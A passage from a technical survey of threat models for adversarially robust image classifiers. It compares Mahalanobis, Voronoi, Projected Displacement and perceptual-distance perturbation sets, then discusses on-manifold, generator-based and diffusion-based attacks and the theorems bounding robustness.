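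- *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) attacks networks using a curved geometry, but derives it from the probabilities that the network assigns to each label. A step is long if it changes the network's output a lot, however common or rare the inputs are.
- Zhang and colleagues test their classifier on 569 breast tumours described by three measurements. They first replace each measurement with its rank in the training data, scaled from 0 to 1, and then use ℓ2 attacks. Averaged over 17 attack radii, their method's error was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for adversarial training with PGD.

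The ranks in the tumour experiment make distance depend on density, but in the opposite direction from the Fermat distance. A change in a measurement counts in proportion to the number of training cases it passes, so the same change counts for more where data are denser. An attacker can therefore cross an empty gap in one measurement while adding almost nothing to the distance.

A first direct test could use two-dimensional data instead of photographs. Sorrenson and colleagues computed accurate Fermat distances on five two-dimensional datasets with known densities. Researchers could divide one of these datasets into classes, train several classifiers on it, and compare their scores in ℓ2 and Fermat balls without estimating the density.

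## Other perturbation sets drawn from the data

Besides density, researchers have defined the set of perturbations allowed to an attacker using the covariance of the data, the labels of nearby examples, and the features a network has learned. Some of these sets address problems that a density-weighted distance leaves unsolved, such as recognising when a change alters the true label. Researchers have used one of them to score published robust classifiers on photographs.

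### One covariance for the whole dataset

The Mahalanobis distance measures a change in standard deviations of the data. If Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the data vary in each direction, then

$$d_M(x,x')=\sqrt{(x'-x)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x'-x)}.$$

In a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation 1 along its length and 0.01 across it, Mahalanobis distance counts a change of 0.01 across the cloud as much as a change of 1 along it. A Mahalanobis ball is 100 times longer than it is wide, however small the budget, whereas a small Fermat ball is round. Rescaling the coordinates or mixing them linearly doesn't change Mahalanobis distances, provided we recompute the covariance matrix Σ.

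Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues used this distance to explain adversarial vulnerability in their 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In their model, the two classes are Gaussians with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. A classifier that fits the data well can still be vulnerable, because a change that is small in the attacker's ℓ2 norm can be large in the data's metric.

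An invented two-dimensional example shows how large the disagreement can be. Let μ = (1, 0.03), with standard deviations of 0.5 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. The class means are closer together in the second coordinate, but that coordinate separates the classes better, because each mean is 3 standard deviations from the midpoint there and only 2 in the first. The most accurate classifier uses both coordinates and has an accuracy of 99.98%. Each class mean is 3.6 standard deviations from the classifier's boundary but only 0.043 away in ℓ2 distance, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 reduces robust accuracy to 29%. A Mahalanobis attacker would need a budget of about 4.2 to reduce it that far. A classifier that ignores the second coordinate has a clean accuracy of 97.7% and a robust accuracy of 97.1% under the same ℓ2 attack.

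The Mahalanobis distance is limited because it uses the same matrix everywhere. In the earlier example of two bands 0.2 apart, the standard deviation across both bands is about 0.1, mostly because of the gap. The Mahalanobis distance from a centre line to the empty midpoint is therefore only about 1 standard deviation, although the density-weighted distance for that move was 1.4 × 10^8. Using a separate covariance for each class increases the Mahalanobis distance to 10 standard deviations, but it does not help with curved data. If a class lies on a circle, its covariance is the same in every direction, and the distance is just a multiple of the ℓ2 norm. Muthukumar and colleagues similarly note that weighted norms in general can depend on the direction of a change but not on where it starts. Researchers have used such non-uniform budgets for malware and credit data.

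### A radius set by the nearest other class

Another approach keeps the round ball but gives each input its own radius. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that any fixed radius can be wrong for the data. For example, if two equally common points with different labels are less than r apart, a classifier that gives both the same label scores better in a test at radius r than one that labels both correctly. They also prove that a radius slightly too large can have this effect even when the classes are separated and every label is certain.

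A radius small enough to avoid the conflict may be too small for other points. In their example, one pair of points with different labels is 0.2 apart and another pair is 1.1 apart. A radius of 0.1 suits the first pair, but it also allows a boundary only 0.1 from a point in the second pair, where a margin of 0.55 is possible.

Their alternative compares the classifier with a Bayes classifier, meaning one with the lowest possible error. Many classifiers can tie for this title, because labels in empty space do not affect the error. Chowdhury and Urner choose the one that gives an empty point the label of the nearest class region. Let B^h(x) be the largest ball around x on which a classifier h gives a single label, and let h* be the chosen Bayes classifier. The adaptive robust loss is

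$$\ell^{ar}(h,x,y)=\mathbf{1}\big[\,h(x)\ne y\ \text{ or }\ B^{h^*}(x)\not\subseteq B^{h}(x)\,\big].$$

The classifier h must therefore be constant on any ball around x where h* is constant. In the two-band example, h* puts the boundary midway between the bands. A boundary 0.05 above the lower centre line fails the test for almost every point in the lower band and scores about 50%, although it scored almost as well as the midway boundary on the density-weighted test. However, the exact loss also heavily penalises very small deviations from h*. A boundary at 0.099 instead of 0.1 would score about 50% too, because every point in the lower band is slightly closer to it than to the boundary of h*.

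Nobody knows h* for real data, so Chowdhury and Urner say this loss cannot straightforwardly be estimated from a sample. They instead find the distance ρ from each example to the nearest example with a different label, and use a ball of radius cρ around the example. If c is at most 1/2, balls with different labels cannot overlap, because neither radius can exceed half the distance between the two centres. A smaller c also makes the exact test less strict.

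This version is easy to define but hard to check, since it still requires the classifier to be right throughout each ball. Chowdhury and Urner suggest testing points drawn uniformly from each ball. A gradient attack inside each ball would be a better check, since random changes are much less likely to cause errors than deliberate ones.

They also use the random points as extra training data and prove that, if labels are certain, nearest-neighbour classification still approaches perfect accuracy as the number of samples grows. The sample size in the theorem grows exponentially with the dimension and exceeds 10^19 for ten dimensions and a margin of 0.1. Fewer samples may be enough, but the theorem offers little reassurance about images.

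Mislabelled examples also cause problems. If a photograph of a horse has a near-duplicate labelled "truck", ρ is almost zero, so the test requires almost no robustness around that photograph.

### Cells around the training points

The Voronoi-epsilon adversary may not cross into another data point's territory. The Voronoi cell of a point x_i contains every input at least as close to x_i as to any other point in the dataset, and the attacker must stay both in this cell and within the usual budget:

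$$S(x_i)=\{x' : \|x'-x_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ \|x'-x_i\|_2\le\|x'-x_j\|_2\ \text{ for all } j\}.$$

This removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness on the training data, whatever the budget. Apart from ties, a nearest-neighbour classifier scores 100% because it gives each cell a single label. But that result follows from the definition, and the same classifier can still label new photographs badly.

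The cells also have almost the opposite shape to a density-weighted ball. Suppose the two bands shrink to their centre lines and the training points are 0.01 apart on each line, directly opposite one another. From a training point, the attacker can move 0.005 along the line, where the data are, and 0.1 into the empty gap between the lines. On the outer side of the line, only ε limits the attacker. Adding more training data makes the cells narrower along the lines but doesn't change how far the attacker can move into the gap.

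### Distance towards other classes

Projected Displacement is the most developed of the rivals. Muthukumar and colleagues designed it to allow large harmless changes while excluding those that alter the true label. They call a direction u from x unsafe if moving far enough in that direction reaches an input with a different true label. Let U*(x) be the set of unsafe directions, each a vector of length 1, and let g*(x, u) be the distance to the edge of the class region in direction u. The threat of a perturbation δ is

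$$d^*_{PD}(x,\delta)=\sup_{u\in U^*(x)}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g^*(x,u)}.$$

The inner product ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the input in direction u. Dividing by g* gives this as a fraction of the distance to the edge, and the supremum selects the direction where that fraction is largest. Every change that alters the true label has a threat above 1, so a perfectly correct classifier is always robust at a threshold of 1, whereas a norm ball does not guarantee this.

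Computing the exact threat requires the true label of every possible input, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate it from training images. For each class, they start with a random image and repeatedly add the one least similar to those already chosen, until they have 50 representatives. The unsafe directions from x point to the representatives of all other classes. They replace g* with half the distance to the representative, since the label usually changes before the perturbed image arrives there:

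$$d_{PD}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,\tilde x-x\rangle,0)}{\tfrac12\|\tilde x-x\|_2^2}.$$

Moving an image halfway to a representative x̃ gives a threat of at least 1. In ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, each image has 999 × 50 = 49,950 unsafe directions. The method needs no training, and the allowed set is convex, so an attack can project onto it efficiently.

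At a threshold of 1, this set is a kind of Voronoi cell, because x′ is allowed exactly when it is at least as close to x as to every representative of another class. Unlike the Voronoi-epsilon set, the cell is not bounded by neighbours from x's own class, so a dense cluster of horse images does not restrict changes to a horse image.

### What Projected Displacement accepts and rejects

In one example, Muthukumar and colleagues changed a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an ℓ∞ norm of 240/255. Turning it into an image of another class had a threat of 3.16. The harmless changes correctly scored lower, at 0.38 for increased colour saturation, 0.82 for random noise and 1.30 for motion blur, but a threshold of 1 would still exclude the blur.

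They then applied 30 kinds of corruption at five severities to 5,000 ImageNet validation images. They treated all of them as safe and compared their average threat with that of perturbations that turn an image into one from another class. A threshold of 1 is about half the average threat of these label-changing perturbations. At the highest severity, the corruptions averaged 0.25 for compression, 0.47 for occlusion, 0.54 for noise and 0.63 for blur. Many of the corruptions had ℓ∞ norms as large as those of the label-changing perturbations, so no ℓ∞ budget could separate the two groups.

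Weather and digital corruptions had much higher average threats, at 2.30 and 2.02. Weather corruptions already averaged 0.89 at the lowest severity and 1.53 at the next. Muthukumar and colleagues explain that the severe versions remove most of the signal from the image. Loss of signal cannot be the whole explanation, because brightening a photograph of a lionfish had a threat of 1.41. Brightening also moves the photograph towards brighter photographs of other things, which probably raises the threat.

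Finally, they tested published robust models in the overlap of an ℓ∞ ball and a Projected Displacement set, both with a budget of 16/255:

| Model | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ ball alone | Robust accuracy, overlap of the two sets |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

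Muthukumar and colleagues interpret the higher scores as a sign that the new limit excludes unsafe changes, but true robust accuracy can never fall when the allowed set shrinks. The change in ranking, with XCiT-L12 rising from last place to fifth, is more informative.

The attack also makes the scores in the second column too high. They ran AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ ball and then projected its results onto the smaller set, without searching that set for the most damaging change. They acknowledge that attacks adapted to the new limit often give lower and more accurate scores. The threshold of 16/255 is also far below the threshold of 1 at which they hope classifiers will be robust, and it lets the attacker move only about 3% of the way towards any representative. The experiment does not test the large blurs and other harmless changes that motivated the method.

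Two variants use extra information about the task. One counts only changes to the part of the image that shows the object, so it gave a background corruption a threat of 0, compared with 1.4 under the standard version. The other gives more weight to changes towards similar classes, such as from one breed of dog to another. With either variant, the models' scores were within a percentage point of those in the table.

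### No penalty for leaving the data

Projected Displacement does not measure how plausible an input is. Muthukumar and colleagues state that even the exact version is not designed to identify out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data the classifier was built for.

In the two-band example, suppose the other class has representatives all along the upper centre line, and take a point on the lower one. With a threshold of 1, the attacker can move the point 0.1 towards the upper band. Moves directly away from that band have a threat of zero, so they can be any length, even though they lead into empty space. For images, the permitted range of pixel values would eventually stop the attacker.

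The method limits movement along the lower band to 0.2, although this movement never changes the label. Some representatives lie diagonally ahead, and moving along the band brings the point closer to them. The method therefore restricts some harmless moves among the data but leaves some moves into empty space unrestricted. A density-weighted distance would do the opposite in both cases.

### Distances between learned features

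A perceptual distance compares two images by the features that a neural network φ computes from them, for instance

$$d_\varphi(x,x')=\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|_2.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues (2021) defined a threat model using a perceptual distance. The hope is that changes that look similar in size to people will have similar perceptual distances, whatever their pixel norms. In the ImageNet tests, DreamSim, a perceptual distance tuned on human judgements of similarity, separated safe from unsafe changes about as well as Projected Displacement.

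But φ is a neural network, and Muthukumar and colleagues note that attackers can fool all of these distances too. If an obvious change leaves the features almost unchanged, the allowed set includes an image that people would consider very different. If an invisible change moves the features a long way, the set wrongly excludes the changed image, and the classifier isn't tested on it. The set is also not convex, so an attack can project onto it only approximately.

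One response is to take the features from an adversarially trained network, which is harder to fool. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, build a path distance this way. They define the length of a tiny step v from an image x by

$$\|v\|_x^2=\sum_k w_k\,\|J_k(x)\,v\|_2^2,$$

where J_k(x) v is the change that the step causes in layer k of the robust network, and the weight w_k stops large layers from dominating. As with the Fermat distance, the distance between two images is the length of the shortest path. The cost of a step now depends on how much the features change, however rare or common the images along the path are. An image generator keeps the path among images that it can produce.

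Zaher and colleagues designed the method to explain classifiers and do not propose it as a threat model. Given a photograph of a cat, for example, they look for a similar image that the classifier labels as a dog. They start with a path from the cat to an arbitrary photograph of a dog and shorten the path by adjusting the intermediate images. They then move the dog endpoint towards the original photograph as long as the classifier still labels it as a dog.

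Their comparison with earlier methods shows how much the choice of distance matters. On photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, a method that penalised pixel distance changed the classifier's answer 98% of the time. But in the features of a separate robust network, its images were on average closer to real images of other classes than to those of the target class. The geodesic method changed the answer 95% of the time, and its images were closer to the target class. This measure is somewhat biased towards the geodesic method, because the separate network is also adversarially trained. In ℓ2 distance, the earlier method's images were closer to the originals, at 0.73 against 1.14.

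If this distance were used as a threat model, it would still depend indirectly on a norm ball. The network that defines it was trained to resist ℓ2 changes of length up to 3, and the choice of ball influences which features count as robust. The distance would also be slow to compute. A ten-point path between 512 × 512 images took 3.4 minutes, and at that rate one path for each of 10,000 test images would take about 24 days on a single graphics processor.

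Work from 2025 on adversarial doppelgängers does not use a distance. The attacker may submit any input that an observer cannot distinguish from the original, so a robust classifier must give indistinguishable inputs the same label. This directly expresses the idea of an invisible change, but indistinguishability is not transitive. Suppose a series of tiny changes turns a handwritten 1 into a 7, and nobody can tell any image from the next. A classifier robust at every image in the series must give the 1 and the 7 the same label. Robust and accurate classification is therefore possible only if no such series connects the classes.

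### The alternatives compared

| Allowed set | Data needed | Depends on direction? | Uses labels? | Main cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density-weighted distance | Enough samples to estimate density | Only where density varies within the ball | No | Fitting a density model and searching for paths | Gives nearly equal scores to very different boundaries in empty space |
| Mahalanobis distance | Enough samples to estimate a covariance matrix | Yes, in the same way everywhere | Only if each class has its own matrix | Inverting one matrix | Misses gaps and cannot follow curved data |
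| Adaptive radius | Labelled examples | No | Yes | Finding the nearest example with another label | A mislabelled neighbour can shrink the ball to almost nothing |
| Voronoi-epsilon | Training examples | Yes | No | Comparing each change with all training points | Gives more room in empty space than among the data |
| Projected Displacement | 50 labelled images per class on ImageNet | Yes | Yes | 49,950 comparisons per change on ImageNet | Does not penalise moves into empty space away from other classes |
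| Perceptual distance | A trained network, sometimes with human judgements | Yes | Sometimes, to train the network | Running the network and projecting approximately | Attackers can fool the network |
| Perceptual geodesics | An image generator and a robust network | Yes | To train the network | Minutes per path | Depends on the norm ball used to train the network |
| Adversarial doppelgängers | An observer's comparisons | As far as the observer does | No | Many comparisons | A series of indistinguishable images can connect two classes |

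Some of these sets could work better in combination. For the two bands, the density-weighted budget of 10 distinguished a nearby boundary from the midway one, but it also allowed very long moves along the band. Adding a Projected Displacement limit of 1 would reduce the reach along the band to 0.2 without changing the reach across it, so the test would still distinguish the two boundaries. The density-weighted budget would block the moves into empty space that Projected Displacement does not limit. On photographs, the combined test would need a reliable density estimate, and it would still exclude harmless changes such as fog.

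## Attacks confined to the data manifold

An attacker can stay near the data without estimating density by searching only images that a generative model can produce. Such attacks test part of the case for density-weighted distances. If most adversarial examples disappeared once the attacker had to stay near the data, a distance that penalises leaving the data would remove most of the problem.

### Searching a generator's codes

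A decoder turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image, and an encoder turns an image into a code. To attack an image x, we compute its code z = enc(x), search for a small change ζ to the code that makes the classifier f wrong, and decode the result. Stutz and colleagues write the search as

$$\max_{\zeta}\ L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta.$$

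PGD works here much as it does on pixels, because the gradient of the loss passes back through the decoder to the code. The budget η limits how much the code can change, but not how much the pixels can.

This search assumes that the decoder produces all the images that occur as data and no others, that a small change to a code gives a similar image, and that y is the right label for the decoded image. To preserve the label, Stutz and colleagues train a separate encoder and decoder for each class, so a search that starts from an 8 can produce only what the decoder for 8s produces. This falls slightly short of their own definition, which requires y to remain the most probable label, because the decoder for 8s might produce a sloppy 8 that looks more like a 3.

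Latent distance also differs from a density-weighted distance, and can even rank paths in the opposite order. Suppose a decoder maps codes spread evenly between 0 and 1 to points on a line. Where the points are crowded, a short stretch of the line corresponds to a wide range of codes, so latent distance is length multiplied by density. The Fermat distance with β = 1 is length divided by density. If two clusters of width 1 hold 99.9% of the data and a gap of width 10 between them holds the rest, crossing the gap is 500 times shorter than crossing one cluster in latent distance, but 50,000 times longer in Fermat distance. An attacker limited by latent distance can therefore cross sparse gaps within a class while moving very little in latent space, but can never leave the decoder's range. A density-weighted ball lets the attacker step slightly off the manifold but not cross a wide gap.

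### On-manifold errors and test error

Stutz and colleagues ran this attack on FONTS, whose generating process they know, and on EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CelebA (faces, which the network sorts into male and female). They trained five networks at each training-set size, from 250 to 40,000 images, and attacked 2,500 test images with η = 0.3. They found on-manifold errors on all four datasets, though these were much harder to obtain than pixel-level ones. The on-manifold changes were easier to interpret. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8 and another the collar of a pullover, whereas pixel attacks added what looked like random noise.

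Stutz and colleagues found that test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together as the training set grew. The link was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST, and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where their decoders imitated the data less well. The success rate of pixel attacks on ordinarily trained networks barely changed. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization, meaning accuracy on new data. They reason that an on-manifold adversarial example is an ordinary test error because the data distribution could have produced it.

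The reasoning is sound when the decoder is exact, but the attack's success rate can still differ from the test error. Test error is the share of the data that the classifier gets wrong, while the attack's success rate is the share that lies near an input it gets wrong. The success rate can be close to 100% even when test error is close to zero.

### How much damage on-manifold attacks do

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, argue that on-manifold examples deserve more attention because they do more damage than off-manifold ones. Their first attack runs PGD on the codes of a generator that takes the class label as an extra input. These are the accuracies it left, beside those under an ordinary ℓ∞ attack:

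| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Under pixel attack | Under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

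Xiao and colleagues used only pixel attacks in adversarial training, which gave little protection against latent attacks. But against networks trained normally, the pixel attack did more damage on MNIST and slightly more on ImageNet, so the general claim holds only in part. The pixel and latent budgets are also not comparable. They chose the latent budgets by the quality of the resulting images, and acknowledge that a decoded image can be far from the original. A different latent budget could have changed the comparison.

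The second attack avoids this problem by limiting the ℓ2 length of the change. It allows only changes along the directions in which images of the same class vary most. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell to 12% under an attack within the 500 directions of greatest variation, 22% under an attack within the 500 directions of least variation, and 5.27% under an unrestricted attack. Changes along high-variation directions are somewhat more harmful, but either set is enough to make the network misclassify most images. Five hundred directions are also about a sixth of the dimensions of the whole space, and a straight move along them can leave a curved manifold.

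The matching result for an adversarially trained network is hard to interpret. The paper reports accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% for two sets of 1,000 directions, but its text is inconsistent about which set is which. Both are also below the 73.22% reported for an unrestricted attack, which should lower accuracy the most of the three at equal budgets.

### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, needed no trained generator because they chose the manifold themselves. Half of their data lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions, and each point is labelled by its sphere. After each PGD step, the attack rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, so it stays on its sphere and its true label cannot change.

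A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones, but the attack still found errors on the spheres. On average, the nearest error it found was 0.18 from the starting point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Density-weighted distances would stop an attacker from crossing the empty gap between the spheres to a boundary placed midway, 0.15 from each. But the data are spread evenly over each sphere, so density weighting gives no extra protection against moves along the surface. An attacker could still reach the errors on the sphere with any budget that allows moves of about 0.18 along the data.

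Gilmer and colleagues explain the errors with a theorem. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so in high dimensions nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. Errors are farthest from everything else when they form a cap around one pole, but even a cap with 1% of the surface starts only 0.10 above the equator when n = 500. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million moves the edge of the cap to 0.23. A 100,000-fold improvement in accuracy therefore little more than doubles the distance. The 60 networks that they trained, with three architectures,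 all came close to this limit.

The theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier, and one is possible here. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that computes a weighted sum of squares, which suits the task. With 50 million training points, it learned a perfect solution. With one million, most of its 500 weights were outside the correct range, but its estimated error rate was still 10^(−11) or lower because the errors in the weights averaged out.

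*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) claims that a different method gives a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest number of samples. It relies on the fact that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. With radii of 1 and 1.3, a new point on the inner sphere is about 1.41 from the inner training points, and a new point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from them. An attacker who moves a point by δ can change these distances by at most δ. The two results are compatible because "near-perfect" can mean an extremely low error rate. By the formula above, an average distance of 0.5 would require a rate of about 10^(−29).

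Geometry limits robustness less for real images than for the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of MNIST digits and was at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A network they trained misclassified 0.7% of the digits, and the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow about five times as much robustness at a similar error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the spheres theorem as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

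### Bounds for smooth generators

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the spheres with a generator g that turns a d-dimensional, normally distributed code into an image. An image's in-distribution robustness, r_in, is the length in pixel space of the shortest change that alters the classifier's answer and produces another image g can generate. Unconstrained robustness, r_unc, allows the change to end at any image, so it can't be larger than r_in.

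Their first theorem requires g to be smooth. In the simplest version, moving a code by t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. If the classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, then

$$\Pr\big[r_{\mathrm{in}}(x)\le\eta\big]\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

At η = 2L, the right-hand side is 0.83. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average norm equals that of the codes, which is about √d. With d = 100 and L = 1, changing an image by about a fifth of that norm is therefore enough to alter any classifier's answer for at least 83% of images.

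The theorem limits how stable any classifier's answers can be, but it does not show that the changed answers are wrong, because it counts correct changes too. If a generator can turn a cat smoothly into a dog, a perfect classifier has to change its answer somewhere along the way. Fawzi and colleagues accept that the limit applies to people too. They conclude that if small changes do not fool people, smooth generators with very high-dimensional codes cannot be good models of natural images.

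Their second theorem shows how to turn any classifier f into one whose unconstrained robustness is at least half its in-distribution robustness. The new classifier finds the generated image closest to its input and returns f's answer for that image. Suppose an attacker moves a generated image x to x′ and the new classifier's answer changes. The generated image closest to x′ must then be at least r_in from x, where r_in is the in-distribution robustness at x. That image is no farther from x′ than x is, so x′ must be at least r_in/2 from x. The proof assumes that the classifier finds the closest generated image exactly, which is difficult in practice.

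Fawzi and colleagues measured both quantities using an image generator with 100-dimensional codes. Each distance below is a percentage of the average image norm, and a quarter of the images had a successful attack within that distance. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers.

| Network | Staying in the generator's range | Unconstrained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 3.3% | 0.39% | 8.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.2 |
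| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4.2 |

Their theorem put the corresponding upper limits at 36% for SVHN and 10% for CIFAR-10. Even the most robust of these networks reached less than a tenth of its limit, so the theorem does not explain most of their weakness. Adversarial training multiplied unconstrained robustness by ten but in-distribution robustness by only 1.4, which is consistent with the results of Xiao and colleagues. On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, an attacker confined to the generator's range had to move 21 to 30 times as far as an unconstrained one. Shamir and colleagues found a factor of about 6 on the same dataset with an autoencoder, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model of the manifold.

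### A bound for attacks along the manifold

*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2019) proves a bound for attackers who move along the manifold of a single class, with distance measured along that manifold. Such an attack preserves the true label unless the classes overlap, so this bound avoids the main objection to the previous one.

The theorem has two conditions. The classifier has to make some errors on the class, and the class's distribution has to satisfy Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality with some noise level σ. Roughly, the inequality requires that a slight change to the distribution never involves moving much probability a long way. Normal distributions satisfy it, as do data spread evenly over a sphere and the outputs of a smooth generator fed with normal codes. Let err be the classifier's error rate on the class, and let ε₀ = σ√(2 log(1/err)). For any budget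 ε ≥ ε₀,

$$\mathrm{acc}_\varepsilon\ \le\ e^{-(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

With a 1% error rate, ε₀ is about 3σ, and a budget of twice ε₀ reduces robust accuracy on the class to 1% or less. On a unit sphere in many dimensions, σ is about 1/√n, which gives the same rate as the theorem of Gilmer and colleagues.

The proof works for any distance under which the inequality holds. It therefore covers a density-weighted distance for a uniform distribution on a sphere, but not for a normal distribution with any β above zero. For the normal distribution, the share of samples whose Fermat distance from the centre exceeds t shrinks roughly like t^(−1/β), but the inequality requires it to shrink at least as fast as the tail of a normal distribution. A bound for this case would need a different proof, and the failure of this one does not mean that classifiers are robust on normally distributed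 data.

Dohmatob also tested a network with 98% accuracy on MNIST. As an ordinary ℓ∞ budget grew, accuracy fell slowly at first and then collapsed, as the theory predicts. This pattern is weak evidence that digits satisfy the inequality, because a network could show it for other reasons.

### Attacks with diffusion models

An attacker can steer a diffusion model's output during its many denoising steps. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) starts from pure noise and steers towards an image that people would label correctly but the classifier would not. At each step, it pushes the image towards the true class and towards a prompt that names both the true and the target class. After the early steps, it also follows the classifier's gradient, averaged over several transformed copies of the image to suppress pixel-level noise. The aim is to exploit misleading cues that many networks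 share. For example, a network that recognises sharks by the sea around them may fail on a shark lying on sand.

The table below compares attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with 2,000 images generated in each run. Every attack except the one in the last row used the network ResNet-50 to create the images. ACA uses a diffusion model to alter the content of an existing image, and AdvClass steers a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient alone. The Inception Score is higher when a reference network gives the images confident and varied labels. FID is lower when the network features of the generated images have similar statistics to those of ImageNet's validation photographs.

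| Images | Success on the network used | Average success on eight others | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% | not reported | not reported |
| ACA | 78.8% | 49.6% | 23.9 | 65.0 |
| AdvClass, similar target class | 99.9% | 38.9% | 38.5 | 50.2 |
| NatADiff, random target class | 96.9% | 51.8% | 26.0 | 66.5 |
| NatADiff, similar target class | 99.3% | 64.3% | 43.2 | 51.4 |
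| NatADiff, random target class, using ViT-H | 98.5% | 70.0% | 15.3 | 88.0 |

NatADiff's images fooled networks not used to make them far more often than PGD's did. The last row has the highest transfer rate but also the worst image quality, and Collins and colleagues attribute part of that success to visible artefacts. FID is also a coarse guide, since by this measure two of the attacks produced images closer to the validation photographs than the unaltered photographs were.

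Neither quality score measures whether an individual image has the right label. Collins and colleagues define an adversarial example by comparison with a perfect human judge, but their main results treat the class in the prompt as the correct label. This is risky when the method deliberately mixes two classes, since a picture of both a burger and a banana has two reasonable labels. If eight other networks predict a different class from the one in the prompt, they may all be relying on the same misleading cue, or the prompt may no longer describe the image. The baseline doesn't distinguish these explanations because it measures the networks' error rate on photographs, not on images that the same diffusion model generates without an attack.

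*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) also nudges each denoising step towards a wrong label, and it can blend in the important parts of a reference photograph to keep the result similar to it. Huang and Tang report that attacks generated against ResNet-50 succeed 97.6% of the time on that network and 51.2% on average on nine others, compared with 94.4% and 23.8% for PGD. They also claim better image quality than earlier attacks. The transfer rates in the two papers can't be compared directly, because they were measured on different sets of networks, and PGD scored 7.3% in one paper and 23.8% in the other. Huang and Tang's formal definition requires only that the generator produced the image for the true class and that the classifier chose the target label, so it assumes that the image still shows the true class.

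### What "on-manifold" means in these tests

On the spheres and in FONTS, an on-manifold input is one that the true data-generating process could have produced. For the other datasets, "on-manifold" usually means only that a trained generator made the image. In the second attack by Xiao and colleagues, it means only that the change followed directions of high variation.

A generator's output can have low density. Stutz and colleagues let each of the ten coordinates of a code for their learned manifolds range from −2 to 2. The standard normal density at a corner of that box is about three million times lower than at a typical code. The output can also look unreal to people, as most of the on-manifold faces from CelebA did.

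We therefore cannot tell from the experiments on photographs how many of these errors a density-weighted ball would contain. For a latent attack, researchers could decode the latent codes between those of the original and adversarial images, then check whether the density-weighted length of the resulting path is within the budget. NatADiff generates its images from noise, so there is no original image from which to measure a path.

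## How defences are tested when the threat model changes

In the experiments on latent attacks, adversarial training on pixel attacks did little to protect networks against attacks that searched a generator's latent codes. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) trained a network against both kinds of attack, then tested it on attacks not used in training.

### One network, several attackers

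Real photographs rarely lie exactly in a generator's range, which makes on-manifold tests hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each photograph with a similar generated image. They trained the image generator StyleGAN on 69,480 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes. For each of these and for 7,200 test photographs, they found the code w whose decoded image g(w) looked most like the original. The decoded images form a new dataset, OM-ImageNet, in which every image lies on a known manifold and has a known code.

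Dual manifold adversarial training runs two attacks on each training image and adds up the losses:

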